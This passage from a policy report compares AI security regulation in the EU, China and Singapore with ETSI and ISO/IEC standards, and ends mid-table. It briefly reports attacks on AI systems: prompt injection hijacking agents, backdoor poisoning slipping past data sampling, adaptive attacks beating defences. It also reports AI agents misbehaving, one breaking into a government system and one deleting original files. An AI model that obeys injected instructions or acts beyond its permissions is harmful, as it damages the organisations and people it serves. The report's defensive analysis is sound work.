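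CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to support the Act, are writing such a standard for Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft known as prEN 18282, takes a provider through the following steps:

1. Describe where and how the system will operate, and list the assets that need protection.
2. Identify the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
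3. Decide which risks are relevant and which the provider can accept.
4. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
5. Test the system, stating how much the simulated attacker knows, and compare the results with acceptance criteria.
6. Document all of this, including instructions for the deployer.

The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention by name, but has only about a page on threats to generative AI, compared with about 11 on poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. That balance is wrong for a bank whose main worry is hidden instructions in loan documents. The draft does not cover ordinary computer security, so a provider could meet every clause and still have its model taken by someone who logs in with a stolen password.

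CEN-CENELEC also concede that techniques for securing AI are not equally mature for every type of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This approach is sensible for an unsettled field, since regulators can examine the written justification. However, two providers could claim conformity with the same standard after taking very different precautions.

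The draft must go through several more steps before it can create a presumption of conformity. Public comment in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standards bodies must deal with the comments and approve a final text, and the Commission must then publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. Approval alone is not enough. The formal vote on the Act's quality management standard closed in June, but that standard is still listed as "Not Harmonized" in its entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

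ETSI's EN 304 223 is already a European Standard, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission sent its request for standards under the Act to CEN and CENELEC, and it has not cited ETSI's standard in the Official Journal for Article 15. Unless that changes, a provider can use EN 304 223 only as evidence of compliance, and must explain how each measure satisfies the article.

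In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 15 that refers companies to two existing standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and ISO/IEC 27017 on cloud services. The guide covers several attacks that Article 15 does not name, including denial of service and the theft of information through a computer's power use or response times. AESIA warns readers not to treat the guide's list of threats as complete.

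### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its requirements are mostly general, such as shipping products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supplying security updates. Some products fall under both laws, such as credit-scoring software that banks buy and run on their own computers.

Manufacturers of such products can satisfy both laws at once. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements legally counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the 2026 amendments repeat it in the AI Act. According to Mondaq, Parliament had proposed such a rule during the negotiations, and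 the Council had left it out of its position.

Without the condition about the declaration, a manufacturer could patch every library in its product, ignore data poisoning and still count as compliant. But the manufacturer usually writes the declaration, so the safeguard depends on regulators reading declarations critically. A bank that builds a system only for itself can't use this route, because it isn't selling a product.

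### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that Parliament approved a delay in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The security duties now apply as follows:

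| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must secure them (Article 55, not postponed) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce Article 55 with fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to AI in products covered by Annex I |
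| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they are older |

Systems already on the market when Article 15 starts to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. This gives suppliers a reason to keep a model that has proved easy to hijack, because replacing it might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. A bank buying a system around that date should ask for compliance with Article 15 in the contract.

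### The most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised access and ways around a model's safeguards. Article 55 covers the laboratory that trained the model behind the bank's assistant, while Article 15 covers the assistant itself if its use is high-risk.

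The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, gives "adequate" more content. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security set a security goal, which names the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include outside groups that don't work for a state, as well as insiders, so the minimum resembles RAND's SL3. To reach the goal, signatories commit to measures such as these:

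- keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased model weights
- encrypting the weights and limiting who and what can reach them
- screening people who could gain access to the weights
- having outsiders review their security, and testing it with simulated attacks.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. It reports its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

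The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exception makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But a thief could still use the stolen weights to prepare attacks on the products of the model's customers, so the exception makes less sense for protecting them.

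OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council restate in the preamble to the amendments. A company that has not signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Unlike Article 15, the underlying duty has applied since 2025 without a harmonised standard.

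### China: security that includes content

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The article on AI describes government policy and gives companies no specific duty to secure a model. Under it, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and encourages the use of AI in cyber defence. It also strengthens ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision.

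The rest of the law imposes the binding duties. It covers "network operators", which includes almost any company that runs a computer network. They must protect their networks from attack, keep logs for at least six months and have plans for incidents. A Chinese bank's AI systems run on its network, so these duties cover them. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures, such as those that disable the main functions of critical infrastructure, from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

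Measures in force since August 2023 set further rules for services that generate text, images or other content for the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities. The measures do not apply to an assistant that only the bank's staff use, but they may apply to a chatbot for its customers.

Three Chinese national standards on generative AI took effect in November 2025. GB/T 45654 covers services, GB/T 45652 covers training and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674 covers data labelling. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so all three are formally voluntary, but a company that wants to launch a public service has a strong reason to follow them because they show what officials expect an assessment to contain.

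The standard on services builds on a technical document of February 2024, which set these numerical thresholds:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | Not fixed | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
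| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The manual check works well for its purpose. If 5% of a dataset were unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 unacceptable ones. The dataset passes only if the sample has 160 or fewer, so such a dataset would pass about once in 500 tries.

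Like other spot checks, this sampling is almost useless against a backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents in the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of containing one, and the dataset would still pass if it did. The software check would examine about 25 of the 250, but a filter for banned content is unlikely to flag ordinary text followed by gibberish.

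The thresholds exist mainly to control content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the technical document groups 31 risks under it. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including anything that incites people to subvert state power. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as infringing intellectual property, and violations of individual rights. Some requirements, such as separating training systems from live ones and monitoring inputs for malicious instructions, address attacks but have no comparable pass marks.

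This makes it hard to compare Chinese "AI security" rules with European ones. A model that resisted every attempt to hijack it would fail in China if it discussed banned political subjects freely, while a backdoored model could pass as long as nobody used the trigger. The pass rates aren't comparable either. A 90% pass rate on content allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, but a model that obeyed 100 of 1,000 hidden instructions would be a poor choice for an agent that can send email. A fair comparison would leave out the content rules and cover only what each country requires to protect against poisoning, theft and hijacking. On those threats, China's AI-specific rules are much less detailed than their many thresholds suggest.

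### Singapore's critical infrastructure

CSA's Guidelines and Addendum on AI are voluntary, but CSA also enforces the Cybersecurity Act. Under this law, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a computer system as critical information infrastructure if an essential service depends on it. The owner must then follow codes of practice, report serious incidents, assess the system's risks every year and have it audited at least every two years. The Commissioner can order an owner to comply, and ignoring the order is an offence punishable by a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

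The law applies to designated systems in 11 sectors, including banking, healthcare, energy and government. A bank's payment system might be designated, but its loan assistant probably would not be, because customers could still pay their bills if the assistant stopped working. An AI model inside a designated payment system would be subject to the same duties as the rest of that system.

CSA tightened the main code of practice in July 2026. Lee (2026), in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*, lists the new requirements for owners:

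- They must use an intrusion detection tool that the Ministry of Defence's technology centre developed.
- The whole board must answer for cybersecurity, where previously one director with relevant knowledge was enough.
- The board must keep a written framework that sets out how much risk it accepts and how the organisation would recover from an attack, and must review it at least once a year.
- By the end of 2027, their other business systems must earn level 5 of the Cyber Trust mark, CSA's highest cybersecurity certification, which covers 22 areas.

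A separate binding code on cloud services was due later in 2026. Owners will have to ensure their cloud providers have adequate safeguards, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are helping CSA write guides for their own platforms. The July changes also shift emphasis from preventing attacks to detecting and recovering from them, according to CNA's *Revised cybersecurity code of practice covers board accountability, detection and response* (2026).

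Most of these changes, which CSA justified by pointing to AI, are about withstanding attacks that use AI rather than securing AI systems. A water utility that uses no AI must still install the detection tool and involve its whole board, because an attacker could use AI to find weaknesses in its network. Article 15 of the AI Act would impose no duties on that utility.

The certification requirement is an exception. CSA extended the Cyber Trust mark in 2025 to cover AI security, so a bank that owns critical infrastructure may have to show an assessor how it protects its loan assistant, even though the assistant itself isn't critical infrastructure. This requirement may affect more AI systems in Singapore than designation does.

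### What ministers said in October 2026

Singapore has no equivalent of Article 15, but ministers have suggested that more rules could follow. On 2 October Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, wrote that safeguards and human oversight should grow with the potential impact of an AI system's actions (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Her example was a shopping agent that a website tricks into buying things or leaking personal details. She discussed criminals' use of AI separately and proposed stronger cyber defence against it.

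Four days later she told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. No government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). On 7 October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, called the risks of agents "extensions of existing challenges" and said the government was reviewing its regulatory frameworks and incident-reporting rules. Neither minister announced a new legal duty or said which uses would count as high-risk.

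Meanwhile, the government is building up its ability to test AI systems. On 14 October, IMDA introduced a guide to testing agents and a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). If a future law required independent tests, such firms would be needed to carry them out.

### Banks and personal data in Singapore

Banks in Singapore also answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risks. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls in proportion to these ratings, covering data, testing, monitoring, human oversight and outside suppliers. The board and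 senior management would be responsible for managing these risks, and institutions would have 12 months to adapt.

Failing to follow MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is. MAS also issues binding notices on technology risk and basic cybersecurity, which require banks to take measures such as applying security patches and protecting administrators' accounts. The notices apply to servers that run AI systems as they do to any others, and a bank that breaches them can be fined up to S$1 million.

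The inventory could make the biggest practical difference, because a bank can't apply a notice or guideline to an AI assistant its security team doesn't know about. Staff can now connect an outside agent to a work mailbox in minutes.

Companies outside finance and critical infrastructure must still provide "reasonable" security for personal data under Singapore's data protection law. Tan told Parliament about one mistake that this duty can cover, in which an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. No one had attacked the company, and a rule about critical infrastructure would not have applied to it.

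### How the duties compare

| | Who must comply | Systems covered | Proof | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 15** | Mainly providers | High-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and a declaration; some need an outside assessor | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **EU, Article 55** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its infrastructure | Following the code of practice, or other evidence the Commission accepts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
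| **China** | Network operators; providers of public generative AI services | Networks in general; public AI services | A filed security assessment for many public AI services | Up to 10 million yuan; suspension of the service |
| **Singapore, Cybersecurity Act** | Owners of critical information infrastructure | Designated systems, plus certification of other business systems | Yearly risk assessment, audits and the Cyber Trust mark | Up to S$100,000 or two years in prison for ignoring an order |
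| **Singapore, financial rules** | Financial institutions | Their technology, including AI | Records that MAS can inspect | Up to S$1 million for breaching a notice; none directly for breaching guidelines |

For large companies, the EU's maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. A bank with worldwide turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million under Article 15. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to slightly larger companies.

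Only the EU has a general law that explicitly requires measures against poisoning, evasion and model theft, and the part that would cover the bank's assistant does not apply until December 2027. Of the three, only China sets fixed pass marks, but these mostly concern content. Singapore's law has the most thorough audit requirements, but the audits cover a whole computer system, in which AI may play a small part or none. A bank operating in all three places would still need its own tests of whether an outsider can hijack its assistant, because none of these laws yet provides a recognised test.

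### Compulsion now, or later

Markets give companies too little reason to secure their AI systems, because other people bear much of the loss. Suppose a leak of loan files through a bank's AI assistant would cost the bank €1 million and its borrowers €4 million. A control that costs €60,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. This would save the bank an average of €20,000 a year, less than the control costs. If the borrowers' losses are included, the average saving is €100,000 a year, which is more than the control costs. Borrowers can't solve this by choosing a safer bank, because they can't inspect the assistants banks use. A legal duty to secure the assistant, or liability for borrowers' losses, would give the bank a reason to act.

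This argument works only if the control reduces the risk, and the case for waiting starts from doubts about that. The European Parliament and Council justified delaying Article 15 mainly on the grounds that a lack of standards, guidance and national authorities threatened to raise costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason, that companies should have the standards before they have to meet the requirements. A company that must comply without a standard may pay consultants to guess what regulators will want, then pay again when the standard turns out differently. Premature rules can also lock in the wrong measure, such as a percentage limit on bad training data as a government's defence against backdoors.

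Doubts about making AI security measures a legal duty are strongest for measures inside the model. A law requiring language models to ignore all hidden instructions would either be unenforceable or ban many useful products. The doubts are much weaker for access controls, logs, supplier records and limits on what an assistant can do. Companies have used such controls for decades, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, could already cite established standards for some of them. Yet the EU postponed all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the one to keep logs. It could have brought the ordinary measures into force on time and delayed only those that depend on new methods.

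Governments also will not learn which controls work just by waiting. They need to know how often attacks happen and what stopped them, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. According to AsiaOne, the company discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities only weeks later. When a member of Singapore's Parliament asked whether developers had to notify the local authorities promptly, Tan said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, and that organisations had to protect themselves.

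Regulators can require companies to report serious incidents before security controls are mature, and the duty places little burden on a company that has had no such incidents. The EU already imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable models, and Singapore imposes one on owners of critical infrastructure. Extending the duty to any organisation whose AI agent can move money, change records or send out personal data would give regulators some of the evidence they say they are waiting for.

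## How Singapore's guidance compares with international standards

A company that follows Singapore's Guidelines may still have to convince customers in Germany or Britain that its AI systems are secure. International standards make this easier because those customers are more likely to know them, and an independent body can certify that a company meets some of them. The best known come from ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

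### Four ISO/IEC standards

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Managing information security | Published; current edition from 2022 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI | Published in 2023 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Published on 14 October 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Privacy in AI systems | Final draft in October 2026 | No |

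Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation decides which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks to information in those parts and chooses controls. It must compare its choices with an annex of 93 controls and record its reasons for leaving any out. Singapore's Guidelines don't call for such a record. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation meets ISO/IEC 27001 and follows its own procedures, and returns every year.

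ISO/IEC 42001 works in a similar way, but covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the planned European edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. According to an unofficial summary, ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard has 38 controls of its own and leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. A bank could therefore be certified without testing whether hidden text can hijack its loan assistant.

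Some companies hold both certificates. *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (The Datatech Times, 2026) reports that a Singapore app developer added ISO/IEC 42001 to its certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, which covers privacy management. A customer should check what each certificate covers, because a supplier might have certified its head office but not the team that runs its models.

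ISO/IEC 27090 is the closest of the four to Singapore's Guidelines. It aims to inform organisations about threats to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them (ISO, 2026). It is guidance, so it has no requirements for an auditor to certify against. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary, says the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. This advice is enough to help a bank list its risks for an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, but probably not enough to design a defence.

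ISO/IEC 27091 will give similar guidance on privacy. ISO registered the final draft in July 2026. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025), the previous draft covered membership inference and the extraction of training data, and suggested measures such as limiting access, removing names from data and filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

### Where the texts match

The table compares the subjects each text covers, not how firmly it words its advice. "Full" means the other text covers essentially all of the measure, and "partial" means it covers some of it. The last five rows take measures from ETSI's or ISO's text and show what Singapore's 2024 Guidelines lack.

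| Singapore's Guidelines | ETSI's principles | ISO/IEC standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Awareness and competency | Full: 1 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
| 1.2 Risk assessment | Full: 3 | Full: 27001, 42001, with threats from 27090 |
| 2.1 Supply chain | Full: 7 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
| 2.2 Choice of model | Partial: 2, 3 | Partial: 42001 |
| 2.3 Tracking and protecting assets | Full: 5 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
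| 2.4 Development environment | Full: 6 | Full: 27001 |
| 3.1 Deployment environment | Partial: 6 | Full: 27001 |
| 3.2 Incident procedures | Full: 5, 6 | Full: 27001 |
| 3.3 Responsible release | Full: 9 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
| 4.1 Monitoring inputs | Partial: 5, 12 | Partial: 27001, 42001 |
| 4.2 Monitoring outputs and behaviour | Full: 12 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
| 4.3 Secure updates | Full: 11 | Full: 27001, 42001 |
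| 4.4 Vulnerability disclosure | Full: 6 | Partial: 27001, 42001 |
| 5.1 Disposal of data and models | Partial: 13 | Partial: 27001 |
| Partial: annex only | 2: limits on the AI system's permissions | Full: 27001 |
| **Gap** | 4: human oversight | Partial: 42001 |
| Partial: 2.3 | 8: records of data, models and prompts | Partial: 42001 |
| **Gap** | 10: informing and supporting end-users | Partial: 42001 |
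| **Gap** | **Gap** | 27001, 42001: internal audits and management reviews |

Ten of Singapore's 14 guidelines have a full match in ETSI's text, and the other four have a partial one. The guideline on choosing a model is a weak match because ETSI has no general provision on weighing a model's complexity against its security. ETSI does require developers to manage the risk of functions a system doesn't need, such as image processing in a model used only for text.

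The gaps in Singapore's guidance are larger than those in the international standards. Singapore's Addendum partly fills the gap on human oversight, but only for AI agents. A company that relied on the Guidelines alone could easily forget to tell its staff what an AI assistant does with their data.

### Checking someone else's model

Suppose the bank wants to build its assistant on a model that anyone can download. The developer has published good test scores but almost nothing about the training data.

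In Singapore, the bank would assess the model's risks as part of its supply chain. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also advises owners to consider how sensitive the training data is when they choose a model, and to release a system only after effective security checks. The bank could note that it knows little about the data, accept the risk and go ahead.

ETSI requires more of the bank, which must carry out an AI security risk assessment and due diligence on the model. Because the model is poorly documented, the bank must also justify its choice in writing, perhaps by showing that no other supplier had a suitable model, and add controls to reduce the risk. It must share this justification with the loan officers who will use the assistant, re-run evaluations of the model, and test the assistant before deployment.

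Under ISO/IEC 27001, the bank largely writes its own rules for choosing suppliers, and the auditor checks that it follows them. If the rules require the security team to approve every outside model, the auditor can ask to see the approval. If they don't mention models, the auditor can ask whether the risk assessment covered them, but cannot insist on a particular test. ISO/IEC 27036-3 gives more detailed advice on supply chains, with 35 pages of guidelines on hardware, software and services in general.

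| | Who must act | How firmly | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore's Guidelines** | System owner | Voluntary; "consider" evaluating components | The risk assessment and the decision to accept what remains |
| **ETSI EN 304 223** | Developer and system operator | "Shall" for anyone who claims to conform | Due diligence, written justification, added controls, evaluation results, the notice to users |
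| **ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001** | The certified organisation | Firm on the process; controls depend on its risks | The supplier rules, proof that staff followed them, reasons for leaving out controls |
| **ISO/IEC 27090** | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Guidance | Nothing specific to this standard |

ETSI gives an auditor the most to check, but it doesn't specify which evaluations the bank must re-run, so the bank could repeat the developer's own accuracy tests and learn nothing about security. Joint advice from the US National Security Agency and its allies is more concrete. It recommends secure file formats, trusted and transparent sources, a registry of models, and performance tests at the start and periodically afterwards, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The bank could write these steps into its supplier rules, and its ISO/IEC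 27001 auditor would then check them too.

A bank that did all this could still miss a backdoor. But if someone later reported a problem, the written justification would show who had approved the model and which controls were supposed to limit the damage.

### Differences behind the shared vocabulary

Singapore addresses its guidance to system owners, who often depend on developers for information and have to know what to ask them. ETSI gives both groups duties. A developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve must tell the system operator, who must tell the end-users. Developers may never fully fix prompt injection, so a supplier that claimed to conform to ETSI's requirements would have to tell the bank which attacks its model still fails to resist, and the bank would have to warn its loan officers.

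ETSI's firmer wording still leaves operators room for judgement. They "shall" apply controls to the risks they identify, but may consider the cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two banks could therefore spend very different amounts on the same threat and both conform.

The Guidelines mention end-users mainly as people who need training or can report problems. ETSI requires operators to explain how they use and store end-users' data, what the system's limitations are and how it might fail, and to announce model updates in advance. For example, a bank's loan officers would be more likely to report odd answers after an update if the bank had told them it was coming.

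Singapore gives far more guidance on AI agents than the international standards do. EN 304 223 does not mention agents, although its rule on permissions applies to them and the UK Government's implementation guide defines "excessive agency". Neither document has a method like the one in Singapore's Addendum for tracing untrusted data through a workflow. ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection, but according to IsecT it largely disregards accidents and insiders, and excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems. An agent's accidental deletion of original files, which the Addendum classes as a "rogue action", is therefore mostly outside the ISO standard.

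The texts also differ on what happens to a model at the end of its life. CSA asks for secure disposal of both data and models. When an organisation decommissions a model or system, ETSI requires it to delete "applicable data and configuration details", which does not clearly include the weights, so a bank could arguably conform and still keep the model. However, ETSI also covers transfers of ownership. If the bank sold its car-loan business along with the fraud classifier, it would have to involve whoever controls the data and securely dispose of its own copies. Singapore's guideline might not apply to the sale, because the classifier would still be in use.

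A customer may also withdraw consent after the bank has trained a model on her records. IsecT's commentary on the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27091 lists this among the problems ISO had not adequately addressed.

### Common sources

The texts resemble one another largely because they draw on the same sources. CSA drew on ATLAS and NIST's work and adapted its diagram of AI risks from OWASP. ETSI lists references for most of its 13 principles. It cites OWASP's AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security, under ten of them and ATLAS under five. It also cites the 2023 guidelines led by Britain and the United States, which CSA used too, under seven.

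Some of the same people worked on several of these texts. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, worked on ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 and co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2025) described contributing the Exchange's framework to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU standard. John Sotiropoulos, who wrote Britain's implementation guide, is a former liaison between the Exchange and several institutes, according to the Exchange's contributor list. The list also includes two people from a company in Singapore.

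Britain's guide cites both of Singapore's 2024 documents, but ETSI's EN 304 223 does not list them in its references. This makes it hard to tell how much Singapore influenced the European text. Borrowing from the AI Exchange can be even harder to trace, because OWASP lets anyone reuse its content without credit.

Agreement between such guidelines is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose experts recommend 80% of useful controls and 30% of useless ones, and a new control has an even chance of being useful. One recommendation raises that chance to about 73%. Three independent recommendations would raise it to 95%, but if two of them were copied from the first, it would still be 73%.

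The texts fall somewhere between these cases. Governments consulted companies, and national standards bodies voted on ETSI's and ISO's drafts, so many people had a chance to object. The issuing organizations also made their own choices. For example, OWASP recommends limiting a model's privileges, which ETSI made a requirement and CSA left out of its 14 guidelines. But people who comment on a draft mostly judge whether a measure seems sensible and affordable. They rarely test whether it stops attacks, so a plausible but ineffective control could remain in the text after every consultation.

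Agreement among the documents is more convincing for controls that have a track record outside AI, such as separate accounts and restricted access. For newer measures, such as monitoring a model's internal states, several of them may be repeating one untested idea.

The texts will probably become more alike. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that it has joined OWASP, NIST and others in a forum called MOSAIC, whose members agreed to coordinate their work on AI security standards. That should spare companies some duplicated work, since a bank could use one list of threats for several purposes. But because these organisations will be coordinating, future agreement between them will be even weaker evidence that they are right.

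### From Singapore's guidance to conformity or certification

A bank that had adopted all of Singapore's guidelines would already have much of the substance that ETSI requires, but probably not all the records. It would first have to work out whether it is a developer, a system operator or both. It would then need, among other things:

- a documented assessment of why it needs the AI system and what risks come with it
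- an inventory that shows how its data, models and other assets connect
- a risk assessment of every permission the assistant has on other systems
- a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities
- notices to end-users about data, limitations and updates.

If the bank had fine-tuned the model itself, it would also need an audit trail for its models, datasets and prompts. It could then claim to conform, but customers would have to judge the claim themselves until assessors agree on how to test it.

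To be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, a bank would have to set the scope of its information security management system, justify the controls it left out, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and then pass an outside audit. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the bank to assess how each AI system could affect people and society. A bank already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse many of its procedures for ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

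No official mapping appears to exist between Singapore's Guidelines and either EN 304 223 or the ISO standards, even though the American Chamber of Commerce asked CSA to refer to ISO/IEC 42001. There also appears to be no agreement that counts following Singapore's guidance towards conformity or certification elsewhere. Such agreements are possible where there is something to test. For example, Finland and Germany recognise the security labels that CSA issues for certain consumer devices, and all three countries base their labels on the same ETSI standard. CSA's AI guidance produces no label or test result that another country could recognise. The Cyber Trust mark, which now covers AI security, is the closest equivalent, but it certifies an organisation, so a foreign customer would still have to ask how the bank had tested the assistant itself.

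## How far the guidance protects real systems

For AI security guidance to protect anyone, organisations have to adopt it and the controls it recommends have to stop attacks. If both happen, organisations that follow the guidance should suffer fewer or smaller incidents than similar organisations that don't. Surveys can measure adoption and tests can measure how well the controls work, but only incident records can show whether adopters are better off. Those records need to cover many organisations, because a single bank could follow every recommendation and still suffer a breach, or ignore them all and avoid one for years by luck.

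### Who has adopted security practices for AI

For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 British businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. About 31% of the businesses and 25% of the charities were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. These organisations gave the following answers about cybersecurity practices for managing AI's risks:

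| Security practices for AI | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 24% | 27% |
| Planned within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| No plans | 31% | 28% |

About 7% of all British businesses therefore had such practices. The 24% may understate how common they are among businesses that use AI, because the group includes some that were only considering it. But the businesses reported their own practices, and a one-page rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot could count as one.

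These figures don't measure how many organisations follow the British code on AI. DSIT reports how many businesses recognised five other government initiatives, and only 30% of businesses recognised the best known, the Cyber Aware campaign. Even among businesses that had come across government guidance on cybersecurity, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

AI guidance also assumes that organisations have ordinary security in place, and many don't. 47% of businesses used two-factor authentication, 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Among large businesses, the figures were 90%, 73% and 48%. A bank's security probably resembles that of the large businesses, but the security of a small company that built its chatbot may not.

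CSA surveyed more than 2,000 organisations in Singapore about their general cybersecurity for its *Cybersecurity Health Report of Organisations*. Private surveys give some indication of how companies there handle AI. According to *Bitdefender report flags AI blind spots in Singapore* (Tarre, 2026), 48% of organisations in Singapore said they could fully see which AI tools their employees used. The rest would struggle to follow CSA's guideline on tracking assets, since they can't list tools they don't know about. Bitdefender sells security products, and its 1,200 or so respondents came from six markets, so the Singapore sample was probably small. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan (2025) surveyed 127 members of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, and found that companies in Singapore were adopting technology faster than they were preparing for its risks.

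In a World Economic Forum survey of 804 executives, officials and academics from 92 countries, the number of respondents with processes for judging the security of AI tools had nearly doubled in a year, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. But people who answer such a survey tend to work for organisations that already take security seriously, so the result is weak evidence about the small firms that make up most of the British sample.

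### Which controls hold against a determined attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking that had looked almost perfect in their developers' tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Developers' results from 2026 are better, especially for single attempts, but persistent attackers still succeed in some settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts got past the safeguards more than half the time.

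A bank can satisfy a recommendation to filter inputs with a filter that stops only last year's attacks. To judge how effective the filter is, the bank would have to ask who attacked the filter, whether they knew how it worked and how many attempts they had. The same questions apply to CSA's Onboarder example if the fall in likelihood from "possible" to "rare" depends on a filter.

Some of the other controls in the guidance give firmer guarantees because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack:

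| Control | What holds however cleverly the attacker writes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious instructions | Nothing | The attacker finds wording that the filter misses |
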